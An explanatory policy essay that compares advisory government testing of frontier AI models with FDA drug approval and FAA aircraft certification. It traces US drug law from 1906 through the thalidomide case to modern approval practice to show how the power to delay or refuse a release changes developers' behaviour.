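# Pre-release AI testing without authority to block release, compared with drug and aircraft approval

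## Three kinds of review before release

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and airlines may not fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Government testers in Britain and the United States also examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often before release. This testing is newer, and developers provide the models by agreement. No statute lets the testers delay or refuse a release.

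The arrangements differ most when a reviewer finds a serious fault. Suppose a new drug damages the liver. If the damage appears during a human trial, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. If the company has already applied for approval, the FDA can reject the application. The company can then run another trial, try a lower dose or abandon the drug, but it cannot sell the drug in the meantime.

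Suppose FAA engineers decide that part of a new airliner's control system does not meet the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that the design meets those rules. The FAA can withhold the certificate until the manufacturer changes the system or shows that it complies.

A typical fault in an AI model is a way around its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that its testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tried, though this took them longer than before. The testers describe the method to the developer, who decides whether to repair the safeguard before release, repair it afterwards, or accept the risk. The AI Safety Institute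 (2024), as the British testers then called themselves, wrote that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions.

### The four reviewing bodies

The FDA is the US agency that reviews new drugs and medical devices. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the agency follows a drug from animal tests through successive phases of human trials, then decides whether to approve it based on the company's very large dossier. After approval, the agency can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

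The FAA certifies aircraft designs, the factories that build the aircraft, and each aircraft they produce. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier AI through a process modeled mainly on type certification, the FAA's review of new designs. The regulator would list the requirements, the applicant would plan a test for each one, and the regulator would check the results.

CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took its present name and the abbreviation CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists the centre's tasks on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

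The British counterpart, UK AISI, opened in November 2023. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

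The two AI testers are also small. CAISI had less than $15 million a year and about 30 staff, according to a CNN story on KEYT's website.

### What a reviewer can do

A review can have up to four effects, and they call for different amounts of legal authority.

- It can produce information. Someone runs a test and learns that the drug harms the liver or that the safeguard fails.
- It can recommend. The reviewer tells the developer what to change, or advises it to wait.
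- It can delay. The reviewer orders the developer to stop until it has answered a question or finished a test.
- It can refuse. The reviewer keeps the product off the market for as long as the fault remains.

In advisory testing, a government body may report its findings and make recommendations but has no legal power to delay or refuse release. It can ask the developer for more time, and the developer may agree or decline.

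Under an approval regime, a company may not sell or use a product until a regulator has reviewed required evidence and approved it. The regulator has a veto, which is the legal authority to keep a product off the market. Carpenter and Ezell stress that an approval regime also includes compulsory testing, and that the testing and the veto support each other. The regulator can dictate how companies run their trials because it will not decide without the results. A government can also require testing without a veto, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 did. It required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government, but no approval depended on the results.

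Two further terms describe who loses when the evidence is limited or the reviewer is slow. The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that the product is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. The default on silence is the legal rule for whether the product is released or keeps waiting if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. This default matters because overworked agencies miss deadlines. The first US law requiring safety evidence for new drugs, in 1938, gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, so agency delays favoured the company.

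| | FDA, new drugs | FAA, new aircraft types | CAISI and UK AISI, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs most of the tests | The company | The manufacturer | The developer, and separately the government testers |
| Can the reviewer order a delay? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the reviewer refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Burden of proof | On the company | On the manufacturer | On nobody, since no legal decision follows |
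| Default on silence | The drug stays off the market | The design stays uncertified | The developer may release |

The American entry in the last column is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. If the 30 days end before the government has reached a view, the developer is free to go ahead. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president would have needed a statute to create a licensing scheme, either an existing one, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

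Other parts of a government may have powers that its testers lack. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models, according to a CNN story carried by KQ2. Congress had not written those controls as a way to review AI models.

### When a developer fixes a fault

A simple rule helps to predict what a developer does with bad news. It fixes the fault before release when the cost of fixing and waiting is less than the expected cost of shipping with the fault. In symbols, the developer fixes if

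C < (p × R) + L + D

where C is the cost of the repair plus the sales lost while waiting, p is the chance that the government holds the product back because of the fault, R is the revenue lost if it does, L is expected liability (what the developer can expect to pay in lawsuits and penalties) and D is expected damage to its reputation. Treating liability as one more cost follows *Certified Safe*, which counts a firm's exposure to negligence claims as an added component of its risk.

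The following figures are invented. Six weeks before launch, a developer learns that users can get its new model to help with cyberattacks. Fixing this would cost $15 million and the delay would lose $45 million in sales, so C is $60 million. A government order holding the model back would cost $500 million. If the developer ships the model with the fault, it estimates a 1% chance of a $1 billion court judgment, so L is $10 million. It estimates D at $15 million.

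| Invented case | p × R | L | D | Total | Cost of fixing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory testing, private report | $0 | $10m | $15m | $25m | $60m | Ships with the fault |
| Power to refuse, 40% chance of a hold | $200m | $10m | $15m | $225m | $60m | Fixes first |
| Advisory testing, published report | $0 | $50m | $30m | $80m | $60m | Fixes first |

In the first case, the testers do their work well and the developer still releases the model without the repair. In the second, the government can hold the release, the developer expects a 40% chance that it will, and making the repair becomes much cheaper than skipping it. (Strictly, L and D should be slightly smaller when a hold is likely, because a model that never reaches customers cannot harm them. That lowers the total from $225 million to $215 million, and the repair is still cheaper.) With these numbers, the repair is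 the cheaper choice once the chance of a hold passes about 7%, so even a regulator that seldom holds a release can have a large effect if the revenue at stake is large.

In the third case nobody can block the release, but the testers publish their findings. The developer now sees a 5% chance of the same judgment, because an injured customer's lawyer could show that the company knew of the fault, and it expects to lose some business customers. Advisory testing then changes the outcome through liability and reputation alone. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* similarly reported that developers had improved their safeguards after the institute's feedback, and that outside evaluation gave companies a reason to make their models safer and gave the public a way to check their claims. This account should carry somewhat less weight because the institute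 was describing the value of its own work.

The extent of these effects depends on who learns of the result. UK AISI planned from the start to publish only a selection of its findings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November 2026, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST still posts the centre's draft guidance and its assessments of Chinese models, but those assessments don't affect an American developer's reputation. A private finding barely changes D, although it may still raise L if the document later comes out in court.

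The cost of the repair matters as much as the factors on the other side of the rule. If the developer in the example could close the gap by retraining a classifier for $5 million, with no delay, it would do so after a private report, since that is less than $25 million. Advisory testing should therefore lead to many cheap repairs and few long delays or cancelled projects. A list of safeguards that developers strengthened after government tests is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence of what they would do about a fault that would delay release by half a year.

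The rule leaves out developers who will pay for safety out of conviction, even when the expense outweighs the financial benefit. It also treats each product separately, whereas Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company earns most from its newest products and so needs a stream of future approvals. Such a company behaves well over its current drug partly because good standing with the regulator can make the next approval likelier and quicker. The rule also assumes that the developer already knows about the fault. Where nobody requires a test, a developer can save money by not looking for faults. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a veto also counters this problem, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the company would set for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the expense of an approval regime comes from those experiments, and comparatively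 little from the agency's decision.

Even when testing is advisory, p is not always zero. A developer that watched the Commerce Department act against Anthropic may reasonably fear something similar. If the developer in the first case put the chance of an improvised order at 10%, its expected cost of shipping would rise from $25 million to $75 million and it would fix the fault. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, described the American arrangement after June 2026 as de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only. Another commentator, in the legal publication Lawfare, traced the same worry to the drafting of the June order, when objectors feared that voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. So a developer that repairs a fault after an advisory test in late 2026 may be responding partly to the test and partly to fear of a power that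 the testers themselves do not have.

### What counts as changed behaviour

To say that a review changed what a developer did, one needs to point to something the developer did differently. Four things qualify:

- a design altered, such as a rewritten control system or a retrained classifier
- a test run that the developer would not otherwise have run
- a release delayed beyond the date the developer had planned
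- a project dropped.

Signed agreements, completed evaluations and lists of discovered faults do not by themselves show that testing changed developers' conduct. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, which is good evidence that the institute produces information. Whether conduct changed depends on how many of those vulnerabilities the developers fixed before launch, and on whether their own staff would have found them anyway. A waiting period is not enough evidence either, because a developer that gives the government 30 days with a model may have built that time into its schedule, leaving the launch date unchanged.

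Most often, the public record shows only that a government tested a model and the developer then released it, which reveals very little about whether the test had any effect. The model may have had no serious fault, or the testers may have missed one. They may have found a fault and the developer released the model anyway. The developer may have fixed a fault that its own engineers had already reported. It may also have fixed faults before the test because it knew the testers were coming, in which case the test mattered a great deal even though the testers found nothing. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer planned before the test, what the testers told it, and what it changed afterwards. Companies and governments rarely publish all of that.

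A regulator that refuses few applications may still keep weak products off the market, because companies that expect a refusal drop them long before applying. Refusal counts miss those products. Better evidence comes from cases where a regulator gained or lost the power to refuse while the companies and their products stayed much the same. Even these cases are usually hard to interpret, because legislatures tend to create such powers after a disaster. A disaster also raises the liability and reputational damage that companies expect, so some of them would have become more careful without the new law.

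## Drug review from 1906 to 1962: how approval came to be required before sale

Congress built the American system of drug approval through laws passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Under the 1906 law, companies could sell medicines without applying first and were held responsible afterwards for false labels. The 1938 law made them apply before selling, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing. Only the 1962 law required the FDA to approve a drug before it was sold. Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws after drug disasters, the second of which involved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed thalidomide, left a detailed account of 18 months of dealings with the company that wanted to sell it.

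### The 1906 Act: false labels, after sale

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company did not need permission to sell a medicine. The government could act once the product was on the market, mainly over what its label claimed. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Clark Stanley, who had been selling "snake oil" liniment since the 1890s. In 1916 the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, tested it and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

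A dangerous drug was legal if its label was accurate. In the 1930s the FDA assembled an exhibit of harmful products, which a reporter nicknamed "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II* of the FDA's history, the law allowed all the products in it.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, though a few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would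 have shown that it was.

The elixir caused kidney failure. It killed 105 patients, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, and many of the dead were children with sore throats. Before the FDA's inspectors reached Massengill, the company had asked more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, in telegrams that didn't mention it could kill. It sent a stronger warning after the FDA insisted. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

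Selling a poisonous medicine was not an offence, so the FDA made its 25 seizures on a charge of misbranding. It argued that "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, who ran the agency, complained of having to rely on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

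Massengill's owner pleaded guilty to 174 counts, and the company paid more than half a million dollars in claims, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. A company that had weighed those costs against the price of a few laboratory animals would have tested the drug. Massengill did not know it faced such a risk, because it had not tested the drug and no law required it to. Other companies may well have tested their drugs voluntarily, but the threat of lawsuits and a ruined reputation already existed in 1937 and did not lead Massengill to run even a very cheap test.

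### The 1938 Act: release if the FDA stays silent

A bill to replace the 1906 Act was introduced in Congress in 1933, and the final vote came five years and one day later, according to Cavers in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The dispute was over how strong it would be. After the elixir deaths, Congress added a section on new drugs, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938.

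Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred companies from shipping a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. A "new drug" was, broadly, one that qualified experts did not yet generally recognise as safe. The application had to include full reports of the safety investigations, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Once a company had filed, the government could do one of the following:

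- Do nothing, in which case the application took effect on the sixtieth day and the company could start selling.
- Postpone the effective date by written notice, to no later than 180 days after filing.
- Refuse the application before it took effect, after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

The burden of proof lay on the company. Officials had to refuse a drug if the company had not run adequate tests, if the results did not show that the drug was safe, or if officials had too little information to tell. They did not have to show that the drug was dangerous.

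The default on silence worked the other way, in the company's favour. It was also hard to correct a mistake later, because the government could suspend an application that had taken effect only after another notice and hearing, and only if new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or the application contained an untrue statement. (OpenAI has proposed a similar default for AI, under which a developer could release its model if the tester missed the deadline.)

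By 1960 FDA staff had found a way to get more than 60 days to review an application, which Kelsey described in recollections that the FDA later published. Reviewers could write to the company that its application was incomplete and list what was missing. The letter neither approved nor refused the application, and it gave reviewers another 60 days after the company sent more material. Section 505 does not mention such a letter. The legal basis was probably the section's demand for "full reports", since an application without them was arguably not a proper application. On the fifty-ninth day the office sent round a reminder to make sure that a letter had gone out if anyone had concerns. Kelsey had heard that a drug once got through because somebody forgot to send the letter.

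The agency had about a dozen medical officers for this work, some of them half-time. Kelsey was shocked by how poor some of the companies' studies were. The 1938 Act required companies to submit safety evidence, which Massengill had never had to do, but they had learned that modest evidence would often pass.

### Thalidomide at the FDA

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. On 12 September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The historian Warsh (2018) writes that the FDA considered the application routine because of the glowing European reports, and gave it to its newest medical officer, Kelsey, who had been there for six weeks.

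Without an objection, Merrell could have started selling on 11 November, in time for Christmas, which the company considered the best season for sedatives.

Kelsey reviewed the medical evidence, Lee Geismar the chemistry and Jiro Oyama the animal studies. They worked in separate departments, and WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes Kelsey as saying they were "not much of a team". All three found gaps in the application. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in the company's translations. Oyama noted that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their apparent tolerance of large doses might mean little. Many of the about thirty doctors' reports Kelsey had were closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says this began another 60-day review period. Merrell sent more information,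 which the reviewers also found incomplete.

In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling of the hands and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more evidence of safety. Joseph Murray, her contact at the company, had seen the letter but had not told her about it. He went to Europe and reported that the problem was minor and perhaps due to poor diet. Kelsey was unconvinced and asked Merrell to question the American doctors who had given patients the drug for long periods. Those inquiries turned up several more cases.

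On 25 May she wrote that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage but had not disclosed it frankly in the application. Murray thought the letter slightly libellous.

The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. A few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, and a foetus might be exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run a longer study but agreed to print a warning that the effects in pregnancy were unknown.

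Murray kept telephoning and visiting. In September 1961, with a second Christmas approaching, Merrell brought its clinical investigators to Washington to argue for release. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* also describes this meeting. Kelsey found it an ordeal. By her account, the criticism stopped when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and it became clear that nobody had the data.

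On 30 November Murray telephoned to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey was "very surprised". She had asked about harm to the foetus on theoretical grounds and had not expected missing arms or legs. Merrell did not withdraw its application until 8 March 1962 and, as far as Kelsey knew, did so voluntarily.

The FDA never refused Merrell's application, although Javorsky and many others write that Kelsey rejected it. The drug stayed off the market for more than 14 months before the news from Germany because the reviewers kept finding the evidence incomplete. Letters saying so let Kelsey wait for evidence without having to prove a case against the drug. Even the longest formal postponement the statute allowed would have run out on 11 March 1961, more than eight months before the German withdrawal, and the FDA would then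 have had to refuse the drug after offering a hearing or let it go on sale.

The delay changed some of what Merrell did. The company questioned its investigators about nerve damage and accepted warnings it had not planned to print. It would not run the pregnancy study, and for most of the period it seems to have put more effort into persuading the FDA than into new research. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell had been selling Kevadon in Canada for almost a year by March 1962, when it withdrew the drug at the Canadian regulator's request. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, because the same company, with much the same knowledge of the drug, sold it in the country where it was allowed to.

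Some writers doubt that the review deserves much credit for keeping thalidomide off the American market. A Cato Institute article (2024) quotes the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that even the stricter rules of 1962 would not have stopped the drug. The strain of rodent that could have revealed the defect was not in common use, and an application of average size might have missed a rare harm in newborns. The article concludes that the FDA would certainly have approved thalidomide under the weaker rules before 1962.

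Under those weaker rules, the FDA reviewed the drug for more than a year and did not approve it. But the researchers are right that no test in Merrell's application revealed the birth defects. Kelsey withheld approval because of poor studies and nerve damage, and the decisive evidence came from Europe in the meantime. If Merrell had submitted better paperwork, or the reviewer had been more easygoing, thalidomide might have gone on sale in 1961 with a warning on the label. The case is good evidence that a regulator can gain time by requiring the company to prove safety, but weaker evidence that reviewers can detect a harm nobody has yet thought to test for.

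### The tablets already in circulation

Merrell was also giving thalidomide away to doctors. Section 505 required the government to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts, and it did not require companies to tell the FDA which doctors had received them. Merrell instructed its salesmen to tell doctors that approval was practically certain, though the FDA obtained these instructions only later. Some doctors were told they need not bother much with records. In her FDA recollections, Kelsey describes the giveaway as a way to make doctors familiar with the product before its launch.

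The company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets, according to HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026), which cites a 1963 congressional hearing. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, a university encyclopedia entry, reports that the tablets went to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant.

The FDA identified about 17 affected births in the United States. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to the American trials, but Kelsey, who worked on the case, linked ten to tablets from those trials and at least seven to thalidomide from overseas. She thought the count was probably incomplete. Doctors had handed out the drug casually, some patients never knew what they had taken, and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths.

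A survivors' group goes further in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, which draws on research by the author Jennifer Vanderbes. The group says that several American companies distributed unmarked samples for more than five years, and that these reached hundreds of pregnant women. If so, the 1938 Act protected Americans less than the familiar story of a country that escaped thalidomide suggests.

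The FDA did not know who had the tablets, so it could not tell whether Merrell had warned them all. In December 1961 the company wrote to 37 doctors, the only ones named in its application, and the FDA assumed that no others had the tablets. The other doctors did not hear from Merrell until February or March 1962. In early April Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just returned from investigating the birth defects in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. The FDA then demanded a full list of recipients, received more than 1,000 names on 25 April, and began sending staff to each doctor to collect the remaining tablets. The commissioner did not hear that Merrell's recall was complete until 20 July, nearly eight months after the German withdrawal.

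The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that a regulator has the most leverage over a company before approving its product for sale, and far less once the product is on the market. The thalidomide case shows that a regulator can lose leverage even before sale if the law lets the company distribute the product without selling it. An AI approval law that covered only the public launch would have the same weakness, since a developer could give thousands of selected customers early access.

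### The 1962 amendments: no sale without a yes

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had spent years investigating drug companies' prices, and his reform bill was losing momentum. His staff gave the thalidomide story to the Washington Post, which put Kelsey on its front page on 15 July 1962. On 1 August President Kennedy opened a press conference by asking for more consumer protection. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that he praised the existing law as the best in the world but pointed out that many patients had received the drug "on an investigational basis". Opposition to the bill collapsed, and it became law on 10 October.

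The *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended the rule that applications took effect automatically and required the government to approve a drug before it could be sold. Within 180 days of an application, or longer if the company agreed, the government had to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing on whether it could be approved. If officials missed that deadline, the company still could not sell the drug, so delay no longer favoured the applicant as it had since 1938.

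The amendments also required the government to consider effectiveness as well as safety, and to refuse a drug if there was no "substantial evidence" that it would have the effects claimed on its label. Congress defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Testimonials like those Merrell had submitted were no longer enough. The government could also now suspend an approval immediately, without first holding a hearing, if it found an imminent hazard to public health.

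Congress authorised regulations requiring a company to send the FDA its animal results before giving a new drug to people. The company would also have to keep records and obtain signed agreements from the investigating doctors to supervise the patients and pass the drug to nobody else. Doctors had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests. The detailed rules followed in 1963.

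| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| When review began | After sale | Before sale | Before human trials, under the 1963 regulations, and again before sale |
| Burden of proof | On the government, to show a violation such as a false label | On the company, to show safety | On the company, to show safety and effectiveness |
| Default on silence | No review, so the drug was already on sale | The company could sell from the sixtieth day | The drug stayed off the market |
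| Evidence required | None before sale | Adequate tests of safety | Adequate tests of safety, plus controlled studies of effectiveness |

Not all of these changes addressed the problems in the thalidomide case. The drug worked as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness might not have stopped it. The new default would have mattered more, because Kelsey would not have had to write the sixty-day letters. The rules on trials most directly addressed what had gone wrong in the United States, where every known injury from Merrell's own tablets involved a drug that the company was not yet allowed to sell.

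Companies had to follow the trial rules even for drugs they were already testing. Kelsey took charge of the new branch that reviewed their notices. The branch had about a dozen physicians and received two or three hundred notices at the start.

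## What the power to refuse changed in drug development, 1962 to 2026

The 1962 amendments applied to old drugs as well as new ones. Since 1938 the FDA had let companies sell thousands of products on evidence of safety alone, and it now had to decide whether those products worked. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine them. Panels of specialists reviewed about 16,000 claims on the products' labels and rated only a minority "effective" without qualification. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and had yet to decide on 167.

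"Not effective" meant that nobody could produce adequate evidence that a drug worked, so some of the 1,051 may have worked. But companies had sold them and doctors had prescribed them for years without a controlled trial to settle the question. Liability gave companies little reason to run one, because patients seldom sue over a drug that doesn't help them but does no harm.

The review took nearly twenty years, partly because manufacturers fought it in court. In 1973 the Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. Hynson* that the FDA could withdraw an approval without a hearing if the company offered no controlled studies. Many of the disputed products stayed on sale during the review.

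### From the first human trial to a decision

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. This contains the animal results, manufacturing details, and the plan for the first trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

The FDA can object by imposing a clinical hold, either before a trial starts or while it is running. Grounds for a hold include what the FDA calls "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to participants, unqualified doctors running the trial, and too little information from the company to judge the risk. The FDA can also stop a phase 2 or 3 trial whose design clearly cannot answer its question. FDA staff found that the agency had put about 9% of the applications from 2013 on hold.

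Trials normally run in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and is used to find doses they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and at what dose. Phase 3, by far the most expensive, usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

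Before phase 3, most companies ask to meet the FDA to find out which result it will accept as proof of benefit, what the drug should be compared with, and how many patients are enough. The FDA's answers are advice, and a company may ignore them, but it knows that the same agency will later judge the trial. Since 1997 a company has also been able to ask the FDA to agree in writing to the trial's design, through a process called a special protocol assessment. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can go back on that agreement only if the company consents or a substantial new scientific problem comes to light.

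Pink Sheet's *Why Drugs Get Delayed* cites an article by Dartmouth researchers who found that companies often did not follow the FDA's recommendations on phase 3 trials, or never asked for any. The researchers wanted the FDA's review of these trial designs to be compulsory.

After phase 3 the company submits a new drug application with all its results. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to accept it. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) analyses 103 such refusals and the 644 reasons the FDA gave in them. About 84% of the reasons concerned scientific deficiencies.

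If the FDA accepts the application, it aims to finish a standard review of a wholly new drug in ten months and a priority review in six. It then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter. According to the FDA's public database, *Complete Response Letters*, this letter means the agency will not approve the application "in its current form", and it describes the deficiencies. The company can fix them and apply again, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. The letters openly withhold approval, which Frances Kelsey had improvised a way to do with her sixty-day letters in the thalidomide case.

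| Stage | What the company provides | What the FDA can do | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | Animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan | Impose a clinical hold | The trial can start after 30 days |
| During trials | New trial plans, reports of serious side effects | Impose a clinical hold | The trial continues |
| Before phase 3 | Proposed trial design | Advise, or agree to the design in writing | The company can go ahead at its own risk |
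| Application to sell | All trial results, proposed label, manufacturing details | Refuse to review it, approve it, or send a complete response letter | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Side-effect reports, further studies | Require studies or label changes, fine the company, begin withdrawal | The drug stays on sale |

As the table shows, if the FDA does nothing, a trial goes ahead, a new drug stays off the market, and an approved drug stays on sale. The agency therefore has the most leverage while an application is pending, when the company needs it to act. To stop a trial or take an approved drug off the market, the FDA has to start the process itself and give its reasons.

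### What companies did after a refusal

The best count of refusals comes from FDA staff. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers the 302 wholly new therapeutic drugs that companies first submitted to the agency's drug centre between October 2000 and September 2012, excluding seven applications withdrawn before a decision. The staff read the FDA's letters and reviews to see what had gone wrong.

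The FDA approved half of the 302 drugs at the first attempt. Companies resubmitted 87 of the other 151, and by the middle of 2013 the FDA had approved 71 of those, with a median delay of 435 days. Altogether, 222 drugs, or 73.5%, reached the market.

The agency refused drugs less often when it had marked them as urgent. It approved 68% of priority applications the first time, compared with 40% of standard ones. First-time approval rates ranged from 31% for drugs for lung disease and allergies to 72% for cancer drugs.

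The FDA refused many drugs that were not plainly dangerous or useless. In 24 cases it could not tell whether the company had chosen the right dose. In 20 the trial had measured something that did not adequately show a benefit to patients, such as a laboratory value with no known link to how they fared. Another 20 drugs had worked better than a placebo but looked inadequate compared with the existing treatment. In 11 cases more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison drug, though the difference was not always large enough to rule out chance. The FDA approved none of those 11 during the study.

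Safety problems were about equally common among the drugs that were later approved (52%) and those that never were (54%). Effectiveness problems differed much more, affecting 39% of the drugs approved later and 76% of those never approved. A company can often answer a safety question with more data or a warning on the label, but it can do little for a drug that does not work well enough.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a drug would earn $500 million a year. A delay of 435 days while the company repairs its application would then cost it about $600 million in sales. A further study of doses before phase 3 that cost $50 million and cut the chance of such a refusal by ten percentage points would be worth running, because it would save $60 million on average. If the regulator could not refuse approval, the same study would have to pay for itself through better sales or fewer lawsuits.

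The 71 late approvals are good evidence of changed behaviour by the standard set out earlier. In each case the FDA delayed release, and many cases also involved new tests or a changed dose. They do not show that every delay did patients more good than harm. Sacks and colleagues recorded the FDA's reasons but did not ask whether the agency was right, and some patients might have chosen one of the 20 drugs that beat a placebo, perhaps because the standard treatment had failed them.

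### What companies told the public

The FDA long treated its complete response letters as confidential. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the agency, published a BMJ study comparing 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with what the companies had announced. They split each letter into separate statements of problems and looked for each one in the company's press release. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, the announcements matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. The rates for statements about effectiveness and safety were nearly as low.

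*Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (PharmaTimes, 2015) reported that companies announced nothing after 18% of the FDA's rejection letters, and that in another 21% of cases the announcement matched none of the FDA's reasons. When the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, 59% of the announcements mentioned it. Companies were even less likely to disclose refuse-to-file letters. Chahal and colleagues found that they had disclosed only 16 of 103.

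These figures help separate the effect of a veto from the effect of publicity. Most of the problems the FDA found never reached investors, patients or rival companies, but the drug's maker still had to address them before it could sell the drug.

In July 2025 the FDA began to publish the letters it sends when it declines to approve a drug. The first batch contained more than 200 letters about drugs it later approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of these letters were already public. In September the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It hoped the letters would help other developers avoid common mistakes.

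According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the agency paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, confirmed the pause in July, and resumed a few days later. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the agency's own regulations. In October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the commitment to publishing the letters, but Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again by 12 November. Publication has been too brief and intermittent to tell whether it has changed how companies design their trials.

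### Drugs that companies drop before applying

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that counting refusals misses most of what the FDA does, because companies design their trials to meet the agency's standard and abandon drugs that seem unlikely to pass. If companies could predict the FDA's decisions perfectly, it would never have to refuse a drug, but its power to refuse would still determine which drugs they developed.

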